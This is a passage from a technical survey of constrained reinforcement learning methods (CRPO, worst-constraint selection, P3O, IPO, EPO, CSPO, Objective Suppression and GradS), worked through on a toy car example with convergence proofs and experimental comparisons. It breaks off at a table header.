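Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO's main advantage is that it responds immediately. It stops updating for a constraint as soon as the estimate for that constraint is within tolerance, whereas the car's multiplier on slow driving would take 20 updates to reach zero. CRPO also has no initial multipliers or multiplier learning rates to tune, and it can start from a policy that breaks the limits.

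### CRPO and the car

With a tolerance of 0.5, each of the car's costs must be at most 25.5. Boundary crossing (30) and driving too fast (40) exceed this limit, and driving too slowly (20) does not. CRPO may therefore step along (−0.8, −0.6) to reduce boundary crossing or along (−1, 0) to reduce speeding. Neither step includes the reward gradient. The table shows the first-order effect of each step, with the vanilla Lagrangian step rescaled to the same length of 1.

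| Step | Reward | Boundary crossing | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO on boundary crossing: (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| CRPO on too fast: (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Vanilla Lagrangian: (−0.45, −0.89) | −0.45 | −0.89 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Both CRPO steps reduce speeding about twice as fast as the vanilla step, because part of the vanilla step's length goes toward slow driving. They also lose about twice as much reward. CRPO's rule allows either step, but the boundary step looks better here because it lowers both violated costs and leaves slow driving unchanged, while the speeding step moves slow driving closer to its limit.

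### Why any violated constraint will do

The convergence proof explains why the choice can be free. It tracks how far the current policy is from the best feasible policy $\pi^*$, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Suppose cost $i$ exceeds its limit by more than $\tau$. The best policy meets that limit, so it beats the current policy on cost $i$ by at least $\tau$, and a step that lowers the cost also brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$. A reward step does the same whenever the current policy earns less than $\pi^*$. If $h$ is the step size, $\mathcal{N}_0$ the set of reward updates and $\mathcal{N}_i$ the set of updates on cost $i$, then:

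$$h \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}_0} \left( J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_t) \right) + h \, \tau \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\mathcal{N}_i| \;\le\; D_0 + \text{error terms}$$

$D_0$ is the initial distance to $\pi^*$, and the error terms come from the step size and imperfect value estimates. The left-hand side only counts the updates for each cost, so it doesn't matter which violated cost each update reduced. With a suitable tolerance, cost updates cannot take up all of training. Either at least half of all updates are reward updates, or the listed policies are on average at least as good as $\pi^*$.

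After $T$ updates, the listed policies' average shortfall in reward and the amount by which their average cost can exceed any limit are both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving either bound therefore takes four times as many updates.

Xu and colleagues prove this in two settings, both with the natural policy gradient, a version of the policy gradient that accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In the first setting, the policy has a separate parameter for every pair of state and action, and both bounds are proportional to:

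$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}| \, |\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5} \sqrt{T}}$$

$|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expression equals $20{,}000/\sqrt{T}$, so reaching 1 takes 400 million updates. Each update also needs a number of value-estimation steps roughly proportional to $T$. The theorem shows that CRPO converges but doesn't predict how long training will take in practice.

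In the second setting, the policy is a two-layer neural network with $m$ hidden units. The bounds then gain an error of order $m^{-1/8}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and further training doesn't remove this error. Halving $m^{-1/8}$ takes 256 times as many hidden units. The proof also assumes that a very wide network of the same kind can represent the true values of the reward and the costs.

For this second setting, Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a 2020 analysis of a primal-dual method, which updates a policy and multipliers together. That analysis gave the same rate as CRPO for reward but only $1/T^{1/4}$ for constraint violation, so halving that bound takes sixteen times as many updates. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2022) removes CRPO's advantage by proving $1/\sqrt{T}$ for both quantities, again up to an error from the limits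 of the network. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the 2020 analysis, attribute the slower rate to the earlier proof technique, so the multipliers were not the reason for it.

Ding and colleagues bound the violation averaged over all of training, so a policy far below a limit can offset one far above it. CRPO checks each policy individually before adding it to its list. Its proof requires only that a feasible policy exist, whereas Ding and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. A policy on CRPO's list can still exceed a limit by the tolerance plus the estimation error, so a designer who needs the original limit met should train with a slightly lower one.

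### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, up to 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in any of five forbidden zones along the track, and the other counts the steps on which the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm to a target height in episodes of 500 steps. One cost penalises applying torque in one direction while the first link swings anticlockwise, and the other penalises it while the second link swings anticlockwise relative to the first.

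The baseline was a primal-dual method with multipliers that started at zero. CRPO and the baseline both used TRPO and the same network, and the results are averages over 10 random seeds. Xu and colleagues tried multiplier step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01 for the baseline and kept the best for each task, which was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot. CRPO used a tolerance of 0.5 on both tasks.

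CRPO's costs fell below their limits much sooner than the baseline's and then stayed almost exactly at the limits. The baseline also ended with a policy that met the constraints, but during training its costs were often too high or needlessly low, and it earned less reward. On Acrobot, CRPO's learning curves were almost identical with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, whereas the baseline's best step size differed tenfold between the two tasks.

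These results support the claim that CRPO responds faster and needs less tuning than an ordinary multiplier, but the baseline is at a disadvantage early in training because a multiplier that starts at zero has to grow before it can enforce anything. The experiments also didn't include PID multipliers, which reduce this delay. Xu and colleagues present the faster fall in costs as confirmation of their better convergence rate, but the later proof by Ding and colleagues removes that explanation. Each task had only two constraints, so the experiments provide little evidence about larger numbers. Yao and colleagues argue that considering one constraint at a time becomes inefficient as constraints are added. CRPO's upper bounds don't contain the number of constraints, but actual training could still slow down within those bounds.

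### Always choosing the worst constraint

Worst-constraint selection penalises the constraint that exceeds its limit the most, whereas CRPO leaves the choice open. Yao and colleagues use a Lagrangian version, which subtracts the chosen constraint's gradient, scaled by its multiplier, from the reward gradient. The car exceeds its speeding limit by 15 and its boundary limit by 5, so the update penalises speeding, and the step is (1, 0) − 2 (1, 0) = (−1, 0). This equals CRPO's speeding step only because the multiplier is 2. With a multiplier of 0.5, the step would be (0.5, 0), and the car would speed up even though it already exceeds its speeding limit.

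Like CRPO's speeding step, a step in the direction (−1, 0) raises the slow-driving cost by 0.6 per unit of step length. The rule ignores this increase until slow driving becomes the worst violation.

Which constraint counts as the worst depends on how the designer measures the excess. Yao and colleagues select by the raw difference between cost and limit, but they score the trained policies by the ratio of cost to limit. The two measures agree when all the limits are equal, as they are for the car. Otherwise they can disagree:

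| Constraint | Cost | Limit | Raw excess | Ratio to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Speeding | 115 | 100 | 15 | 1.15 |

Speeding is the worst constraint by raw excess, even though the car has three times the permitted number of collisions. Raw excess also depends on units. If the designer counted speeding in blocks of ten time steps, its cost would be 11.5 and its limit 10, and collisions would be the worst constraint by raw excess as well as by ratio. Ratios avoid this problem but are undefined for a limit of zero, which a designer might well want for collisions. Using the same CRPO tolerance for every cost also creates a problem of scale, because 0.5 is 25% of the collision limit but only 0.5% of the speeding limit.

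### Two meanings of "min-max"

Yao and colleagues call worst-constraint selection "Min-Max", because it tries to minimise the largest violation:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; \left( J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i \right)$$

Worst-constraint selection differs from the min-max problem behind Lagrangian methods, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda)$, in which an opponent chooses the multipliers. If the opponent had a fixed total weight of 1 to divide among the constraints, it would maximize the penalty by putting all of that weight on the largest violation, which is worst-constraint selection. In the Lagrangian problem, the total weight has no upper limit, several constraints can have positive weights at once, and the reward is part of the objective. A learned multiplier also changes gradually, while the worst constraint can change from one update to the next.

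In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of following the largest violation to include the reward. They study policies that must perform well in the worst case over a set of possible environments. They prove that in this setting the reward gradient and the weighted cost gradient can cancel at a suboptimal policy, which leaves a Lagrangian method stuck. Their alternative follows only the gradient of whichever is larger, the shortfall from a target reward or the worst violation. They originally claimed that this finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws the proof and the main result. The problem of cancelling gradients also doesn't carry over to an ordinary CMDP with one parameter per state and action, where the policy gradient can maximise the Lagrangian for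 any fixed multipliers. The paper therefore gives little reason to prefer single-constraint updates in ordinary problems.

### Balancing the constraints over time

An update that handles only one constraint often cannot keep the policy at the optimum. At the optimum, the reward gradient equals a weighted sum of the binding constraints' gradients. If two of these gradients have positive weights and are not parallel, neither can cancel the reward gradient alone.

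For example, suppose the car's only binding constraints are boundary crossing, with gradient (0.8, 0.6), and a new limit on time spent braking, with gradient (0.8, −0.6). The reward gradient is still (1, 0). Weighting both constraint gradients by 0.625 and adding them gives (1, 0), which equals the reward gradient, so the policy is at an optimum and a Lagrangian method with those multipliers would stay there. With only the boundary constraint, the step is (1 − 0.8λ, −0.6λ), which is not zero for any λ. A method that handles one constraint per update must therefore keep changing the policy even when it is already optimal.

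It can still balance the gradients over many updates. In this example, 8 reward steps, 5 boundary steps and 5 braking steps of equal length add up to zero:

$$8\,(1, 0) - 5\,(0.8, 0.6) - 5\,(0.8, -0.6) = (0, 0)$$

The ratio of boundary steps to reward steps is 5/8, or 0.625, which is the optimal multiplier. This is an instance of a general result. *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization* (2019), a survey, traces the idea of switching between objective and constraint steps to the mathematician Boris Polyak. It merges several constraints into one by taking their maximum, so each constraint step reduces the worst violation. For convex problems on a bounded set, a weighted average of the points that passed the check comes within any chosen accuracy $\epsilon$ of the optimum, after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Approximate multipliers can then be read off the history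 of the run:

$$\bar{\lambda}_i = \frac{\text{total step size spent on constraint } i}{\text{total step size spent on the objective}}$$

So a switching method does weigh the constraints against one another, through how often it acts on each.

The convex theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. CRPO avoids this by drawing one policy from its list. Its theorem bounds the expected reward of that draw, though any particular draw may be worse than average. The survey also describes a variant that returns the best point that passed the check, and a designer could do the same with CRPO's list if the reward estimates are reliable.

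Switching also helps with the earlier choice between a fast route (cost 40) and a slow one (cost 10) under a limit of 25. CRPO raises the probability of the fast route while the cost is within tolerance and lowers it otherwise, so with small steps the policy hovers around the optimal even mix of the two routes. With a tolerance of 0.5 and accurate estimates, no policy on CRPO's list takes the fast route more than about 52% of the time.

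### Back and forth near the limits

A switching method's step size affects how closely it settles. The next table shows the original car under CRPO with worst-constraint selection, a tolerance of 0.5 and steps of length 5. The gradients stay constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Update | Step | Boundary crossing | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | Reduce too fast | 26 | 35 | 23 |
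| 2 | Reduce too fast | 22 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | Reduce too fast | 18 | 25 | 29 |
| 4 | Reduce too slow | 18 | 28 | 24 |
| 5 | Reduce too fast | 14 | 23 | 27 |
| 6 | Reduce too slow | 14 | 26 | 22 |
| 7 | Reduce too fast | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| 8 | Raise reward | 14 | 26 | 22 |

The first three updates bring speeding down to its limit but push slow driving over its limit. The next four alternate between these two conflicting constraints until the policy meets all the limits. After that, updates 7 and 8 repeat forever, and every second policy goes on the list. Those policies have a speeding cost of 21, while the best feasible policy would have a speeding cost of 25 and earn 4 more units of reward. Shorter steps would narrow the gap but take longer to reach the limits, which is why the step size in CRPO's theorem shrinks as the planned number of updates grows.

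*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) criticises CRPO for this movement between reward and cost steps, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) also describes it as a tendency of the method. In the original CRPO experiments, costs stayed almost exactly at their limits, but the plotted curves are averages over 10 runs, which can hide oscillations within each run.

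Gu and colleagues replace the sharp switch with a band around each limit. An update only reduces the cost when the cost is above the band, and only raises the reward when the cost is below it. Inside the band, the update combines both gradients after removing the parts that conflict. On simulated tasks with a walking robot and a humanoid learning to stand up, this method earned more reward than CRPO at lower cost. They also tried several bands on the walking task, and all balanced reward and safety better than CRPO. Their comparison concerns the conflict between reward and cost, so it doesn't show whether a band would also help when two constraints conflict.

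Noise in the cost estimates makes the switching worse. When a cost is close to its threshold, a small error in its estimate can make CRPO take a cost step instead of a reward step, whereas with a multiplier the same error changes the next step only slightly. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) tests a remedy on a version of Cartpole with the same two kinds of constraint, in which several machines collect experience separately. The reward converged faster when the switch was based on a running estimate that carried over information from earlier updates than when it was based only on the latest estimate. Common ways of reducing noise in policy gradients, such as capping the weights on old experience, did not stabilise the switch enough.

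## Can fixed penalties and barriers replace learned multipliers?

Penalty and barrier methods have no multipliers to learn. They add a fixed function of each cost to the objective and, unlike CRPO, keep the reward in every update. These functions depend on the cost's limit, whereas a hand-picked weight penalizes every unit of cost equally.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge the agent only for the part of each cost that exceeds its limit. Their algorithm, P3O, builds on PPO and aims to maximise:

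$$J_R(\pi) - \rho \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0, \; J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

The sum is a hinge penalty: it is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line. The coefficient $\rho$ is the same for every cost. In the policy gradient, each exceeded cost has weight $\rho$ and every other cost has weight 0. With $\rho = 2$, the car's step is:

$$(1, 0) - 2\,(0.8, 0.6) - 2\,(1, 0) = (-2.6, -1.2)$$

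This is the vanilla Lagrangian step without the slow-driving term, and the slow-driving cost now rises by 0.6 per unit of step size. The penalty starts only if that cost passes 25.

The hinge also solves the earlier problem of how to combine the fast route (reward 10, cost 40) and the slow route (reward 4, cost 10) under a limit of 25. With $\rho = 0.3$, the fast route scores 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 5.5 and the slow route scores 4. An even mix scores 7 because its cost is exactly 25 and it incurs no penalty. An ordinary weight of 0.3 would make the slow route best, but the hinge makes the even mix best for any $\rho$ above 0.2.

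A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the hinge is exact if $\rho$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Write $\Delta_i$ for the amount by which a policy exceeds limit $i$, $\lambda_i^*$ for the optimal multipliers and $\pi^*$ for the best feasible policy. The main step of the proof is a chain of inequalities that holds for any policy $\pi$:

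$$J_R(\pi) - \rho \sum_i \max(0, \Delta_i) \;\le\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i^* \max(0, \Delta_i) \;\le\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i^* \Delta_i \;\le\; J_R(\pi^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $\rho$ is at least as large as every multiplier, and the second because $\max(0, \Delta_i)$ is at least $\Delta_i$. The third holds if $\pi^*$ maximises the Lagrangian. Therefore, no policy can score higher than $\pi^*$, whose penalty is zero.

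The proof has two weak points. First, when $\rho$ equals the largest multiplier, an unsafe policy can tie with the best feasible one. For example, at $\rho = 0.2$, the fast route also scores 7. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by requiring a strictly larger coefficient. Second, the third inequality may not hold for a neural network, because its best feasible parameters need not maximise the Lagrangian over all parameters.

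### Why the right coefficient is unknown

An optimal multiplier is the extra reward the best policy could earn if the cost limit were one unit higher. In the route example, raising the limit by one unit lets the car take the fast route on another 1/30 of trips. The fast route earns 6 more than the slow one, so the multiplier is 6/30 = 0.2. Calculating this requires the reward and cost of both routes, which a designer doesn't know before training. The multiplier also depends on the units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten would raise it to 2.

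A very large coefficient is not a safe default. P3O estimates the effect of an update from experience that the previous policy collected, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error is of order:

$$\rho \, N \sqrt{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If either $\rho$ or the number of constraints $N$ doubles, $\delta$ must be cut to a quarter to keep this bound from loosening. A shared coefficient must also be large enough for the constraint with the highest multiplier. If collisions need a coefficient of 10 and speeding needs 0.2, the penalty for speeding is fifty times larger than necessary, and a small error in the estimated speeding cost can switch it on or off.

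Zhang and colleagues suggest two remedies. One raises $\rho$ by a constant factor after each gradient step, up to a maximum. The other rescales each action's estimated advantage (how much better or worse it is than the policy's average action) to a standard range. They report that a fixed coefficient then works well across tasks and that learning is stable over a wide range of coefficient values.

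On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with a single cost limit of 50, P3O earned a reward of 253.92 at a cost of 46.18. PPO with a learned multiplier earned 189.82 at a cost of 27.71, leaving almost half of the allowed cost unused. The only task with two constraints was navigation, with limits of 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. P3O met both limits, while versions that penalised only one cost exceeded the other limit. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a Lagrangian method on this task, so these results don't show whether fixed penalties handle two constraints better than multipliers do.

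### Barriers and exterior penalties

Interior-point policy optimisation, or IPO, approaches the limits from inside the feasible region. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithmic barrier to PPO's objective:

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(d_i - J_{C_i}(\pi)\right)$$

As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The implied multiplier on cost $i$ in the gradient is $1 / \left(k \, (d_i - J_{C_i})\right)$. With $k = 10$, this is 0.02 for a cost 5 below its limit, 0.2 for one 0.5 below and 1 for one 0.1 below. Near the limit, a small error in the cost estimate can therefore change the step a lot.

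Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier loses at most $N/k$ in the objective, provided the optimal policy stays strictly within the limits. With three constraints and $k = 10$, the loss is at most 0.3. In their experiments, a larger $k$ raised both reward and constraint cost and slowed convergence, so a designer can use binary search to look for a suitable $k$.

The car can't start training with this method because it exceeds the boundary limit by 5, and the logarithm of −5 is undefined. Another method would first have to bring it within all three limits. With a single constraint, training can often start from a policy that does almost nothing, but a parked car breaks the limit on slow driving. *CaT* (2024) reports a related problem on a legged robot with many constraints. Ending the episode at a violation prevented learning entirely, possibly because the untrained robot always broke some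 constraint.

Liu and colleagues tested two constraints in a task where the agent collects apples and avoids bombs and mines. On average over 10 runs, IPO met both limits in all three versions of the task, but they ran no competing method. They report that an untrained agent in the bomb-only version had a cost of around 0.8, well above the limit of 0.1 in their main experiment. Their pseudocode has no step for an agent that starts above the limit, so the code must have handled this in a way the paper doesn't describe.

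Exterior penalties approach the limits from outside and can start from any policy. Gao and colleagues argue that P3O's linear penalty is too weak for severe violations. The car's hinge penalty, for example, gives the same weight to boundary crossing, which is 5 over its limit, as to speeding, which is 15 over. Their method, EPO, penalises the excess near the limit, the squared excess far above it, and an equal mix of the two in between. EPO also raises the overall penalty coefficient during training.

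A squared penalty can't hold the policy at the limit by itself, because its slope shrinks to zero there while the reward keeps pushing. The route example shows where each function leaves the policy:

| Function | Setting | Final cost (limit 25) | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, too weak | $\rho = 0.1$ | 40 | 10 |
| Hinge | $\rho = 0.3$ | 25 | 7 |
| Squared excess | coefficient 0.2 | 25.5 | 7.1 |
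| Logarithmic barrier | $k = 10$ | 24.5 | 6.9 |

Gao and colleagues tested EPO on eight tasks with one cost each and three runs per method. They report that EPO achieved better reward and constraint satisfaction overall than the earlier methods, although PPO with a learned multiplier got higher reward on two tasks, with large swings in cost. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) combines an exact penalty with a barrier that limits how much of the remaining cost allowance each update can use.

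### Fixed coefficients on a walking robot

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed coefficients with learned multipliers under several constraints at once. They trained a 70 cm humanoid robot to walk in simulation, limiting its energy to 60 joules and the asymmetry between its left and right sides to 0.05. Each result is an average over 10 runs.

PPO with learned multipliers met both limits. P3O, with a coefficient of 1 for each cost, also met them but took longer. IPO missed the energy limit with a barrier coefficient of 1, and with a coefficient of 10 its policy became so cautious that episodes ended early. CRPO could meet the limits but converged unstably. Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary PPO with fixed energy weights across three orders of magnitude, but none gave a good balance.

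Huang and colleagues then added limits on self-collision, foot clearance and the speed of the feet on contact. Learned multipliers came closer to meeting the foot-speed limit than P3O and IPO, which both missed it. All three methods failed to meet the self-collision limit, and episodes were much shorter than with two constraints. They suggest that the robot's observations made self-collision hard to predict, which no choice of weights would fix.

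This is evidence for multipliers, but the penalties had little tuning. P3O and IPO used a coefficient of 1 for all five costs, although Huang and colleagues argue that costs of different sizes need separate coefficients. Tuned coefficients might have done better, but that would have required choosing five of them. The multipliers all started at zero with the same learning rate, and in the two-constraint task, changing the energy multiplier's learning rate a hundredfold left final energy use nearly the same. Huang and colleagues also had a reason to favour the Lagrangian method, since it is their own.

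Barriers can work on other robots, even with many constraints. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained several legged robots to cross difficult terrain, using a method that Huang and colleagues describe as an extension of IPO. Huang and colleagues suspect that far fewer policies are feasible for two-legged robots than for four-legged ones.

### Shrinking the reward when risk rises

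Objective Suppression reduces the weight on the reward in dangerous situations. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications*, use one critic to predict future reward, $Q_R$, and others to predict each future cost, $Q_i$. They weight the gradient of each action's log-probability by:

$$e^{-\nu \sum_i Q_i} \, Q_R - \sum_i w_i \, Q_i^2$$

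Suppose $\nu$ and both weights $w_i$ are 1. If the predicted costs are 0.5 for collisions and 0.1 for leaving the lane, the reward keeps 55% of its usual weight. If they are 0.05 and 0.01, it keeps 94%. The method therefore acts like a separate multiplier for every state and action. Zhou and colleagues derive it from a model that limits risk in rare states as well as on average. But the formula contains no cost limits, and the designer must still choose $\nu$ and every $w_i$.

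Zhou and colleagues tested it on two tasks, each with two constraints. They added it to Recovery RL, a method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk of an action is too high. They compared this with Recovery RL alone, with its risk critic trained during the task instead of beforehand on demonstrations, and with a reward penalty, which uses a tuned weighted sum of reward and costs. They didn't compare it with a Lagrangian method.

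In the first task, a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The results are averages over five runs of 20 million steps.

| Method on Ant | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 1133.63 | 69.70 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1279.62 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| Objective Suppression, $\nu = 3$ | 1215.49 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
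| Objective Suppression, $\nu = 1$ | 1175.79 | 2.93 | 0.54 |

With $\nu = 3$, collisions fell by a third and reward fell by 5%. With $\nu = 1$, collisions fell by 55% and reward by 8%, but collapses rose from 0.42 to 0.54. That rise is uncertain because the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.12. If it is real, the agent partly replaced collisions with collapses. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Recovery RL, whose recovery policy tended to collapse in front of obstacles when the weight on collapsing was low.

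It is also odd that $\nu = 1$ had fewer collisions and less reward than $\nu = 3$. According to the formula, a larger $\nu$ shrinks the reward more, so $\nu = 3$ should be more cautious. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

The second task used Safe Bench, a set of simulated driving scenarios. The car earned reward for progress along its route and had to avoid collisions and stay in its lane. The results are averages over three runs of 200,000 steps.

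| Method on Safe Bench | Task reward | Collisions | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 159.42 | 0.55 | 63.03 |
| Recovery RL | 124.80 | 0.24 | 33.35 |
| Objective Suppression | 83.17 | 0.078 | 13.04 |

Compared with Recovery RL, collisions fell by 68% and lane departures by 61%, but reward also fell by a third. Compared with the reward penalty, reward fell by almost half. With only three runs and a standard deviation of 50.19 for Recovery RL's reward, the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as small and write in their abstract that the method can match the baselines' reward, but "small" fits the Ant task much better.

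A car that makes less progress has fewer chances to crash or leave its lane, so some of the safety gain may come from driving less. Dividing by reward roughly corrects for this, and per unit of reward, collisions were still about 51% lower than with Recovery RL and lane departures about 41% lower. The method probably did make driving safer, but it also substantially reduced progress.

### Adding a penalty to a learned multiplier

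Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the learned multiplier and add a temporary correction while a limit is exceeded. The effective multiplier is:

$$\lambda_i + \alpha \, \frac{\max(0, \Delta_i)}{\|\nabla J_{C_i}\|^2}$$

The fraction comes from the shortest step that would bring the cost back to its limit if the cost changed linearly with the parameters. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that step to aim for. A steep cost responds strongly to small parameter changes, so it gets a smaller correction. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the car's effective multiplier on speeding would be 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5. If the speeding gradient were twice as long, the effective multiplier would be about 3.1. The correction disappears as soon as the policy meets the limit, while the ordinary multiplier continues to adjust slowly.

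Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with earlier methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's final cost met this limit, and the number on which it met a looser limit of 27.

| Method | Tasks at 25 or below (of 9) | Tasks at 27 or below | Tasks at 25 or below with more reward than CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
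| CSPO | 9 | 9 | – |
| PPOLag | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| CPPOPID | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| EPO | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| IPO | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The two older Lagrangian methods, PPOLag and CPPOPID, mostly exceeded the limit by a little, whereas IPO often exceeded it by more. EPO was safe but cautious. On the five tasks with speed limits, its costs were between 10.9 and 19.2, and it got less reward than CSPO on four of them. On the Hopper task, P3O met the limit but got a reward of 1255, compared with 1692 for CSPO.

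CSPO also returned to the limit faster than PPOLag on all nine tasks. On one navigation task, violations lasted an average of 3.1 training rounds with CSPO and 7.1 with PPOLag. APPO, which adds a squared penalty to a learned multiplier without adjusting for steepness, recovered faster than CSPO on three tasks. The reported recovery times don't include P3O, IPO or EPO. CSPO also had a tuning advantage because it used one value of $\alpha$ for navigation and another for speed limits, while P3O and IPO each used a single penalty factor throughout.

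None of CSPO's tests had more than one constraint. Belouadah and colleagues give a formula for several constraints, in which each cost gets its own correction, but they leave extending the method to multiple constraints for future work. The car shows why the extension may not be simple. With $\alpha = 1$, a step size of 1 and constant gradients, the corrections alone give the step:

$$-5\,(0.8, 0.6) - 15\,(1, 0) = (-19, -3)$$

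Each correction is the right size for its own cost, but the two gradients overlap, so together they overcorrect. Speeding falls from 40 to 21 and boundary crossing from 30 to 13, both below the limit of 25, while slow driving rises from 20 to 29 and exceeds its own limit.

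## How do gradient-based methods resolve conflicts between constraints?

GradS and gradient integration compare the cost gradients before each step to check whether lowering one cost would raise another, which none of the methods so far does. GradS then discards some of the gradients, while gradient integration looks for a step that works for all of them.

### Ideas from multi-task learning

The same problem arises in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and a step that helps one can harm another. A common remedy is gradient surgery, or PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020. *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) describes it as projecting each task's gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the others. In the car example, the direction that lowers speeding fastest is (−1, 0), and the one that lowers slow driving fastest is (0.6, −0.8). Their inner product is −0.6,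 so they oppose each other. Gradient surgery subtracts the opposing part from each, which leaves (−0.64, −0.48) and (0, −0.8). Each still lowers its own cost and no longer raises the other.

Multiple-gradient descent (Désidéri, 2012) looks for a single direction that improves every objective. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients and steps in the opposite direction. For boundary crossing and speeding, the shortest average is (0.9, 0.3), halfway between the two gradients, and a step against it lowers both costs equally. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every objective to first order. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) extends this idea from parameters to actions. When the predicted cost is above its limit, the agent explores only in directions that should neither lower the reward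 nor raise the cost.

Both of the original techniques are designed to improve every objective at every step. They don't account for limits, even though a cost that is already under its limit can safely rise a little.

### GradS step by step

Yao and colleagues run GradS before each policy update. It turns the $N$ cost gradients into a single penalty:

1. Shuffle the constraints.
2. Put the first constraint in a candidate set $\mathcal{G}$.
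3. Go through the others in order. Add a constraint to the set if the cosine between its gradient and every gradient already there lies strictly between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$. Otherwise, drop it for this update.
4. Draw one constraint from the set at random, with equal chances.
5. Multiply its gradient by its multiplier and by $|\mathcal{G}|/N$, the share of constraints that survived.

The policy then follows the reward gradient minus this penalty. Dropping constraints should prevent the double counting that redundant gradients can cause and the stalling that conflicting gradients can cause. Yao and colleagues randomly pick one of the remaining gradients instead of adding them all because they expect the randomness to help exploration, and they scale the result for stability. Shuffling the constraints prevents the same one from being dropped every time.

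The scaling also fixes the average weights. A survivor has a $1/|\mathcal{G}|$ chance of being the one drawn and then gets a weight of $|\mathcal{G}|/N$. The set's size cancels, so for a given policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] = \frac{P(i \text{ survives})}{N}$$

GradS always keeps the first constraint in its shuffled order, and each constraint comes first with probability $1/N$. Each constraint's average weight therefore lies between $1/N^2$ and $1/N$, compared with 1 in the vanilla sum. The random-constraint baseline, which draws one constraint without comparing gradients, gives each an average weight of exactly $1/N$, so for the same multipliers GradS never penalises a constraint more heavily on average than this baseline.

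### The six orders for the car

Suppose the redundancy threshold $\kappa$ is 0.7 and the conflict threshold $\sigma$ is 0.5. Boundary crossing and speeding are then redundant (cosine 0.8), speeding and slow driving conflict (−0.6), and boundary crossing and slow driving can stay together (0). Three constraints have six possible orders:

| Order after shuffling | Survivors | Weight of the constraint drawn |
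|---|---|---|
| Boundary, fast, slow | Boundary, slow | 2/3 |
| Boundary, slow, fast | Boundary, slow | 2/3 |
| Fast, boundary, slow | Fast | 1/3 |
| Fast, slow, boundary | Fast | 1/3 |
| Slow, boundary, fast | Boundary, slow | 2/3 |
| Slow, fast, boundary | Boundary, slow | 2/3 |

Boundary crossing and slow driving each survive in four orders, so each has an average weight of 2/9. Speeding survives only when it comes first, so its average weight is 1/9, the lowest possible with three constraints. Yet the speeding cost exceeds its limit the most, by 15, while slow driving gets twice the weight despite being 5 under its limit.

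In this example, GradS draws each constraint a third of the time. The next table shows the resulting steps, which include the reward gradient, with all multipliers set to 2. The last three columns give the first-order change in each cost per unit of step size.

| Constraint drawn | Step | Boundary crossing | Too fast | Too slow |
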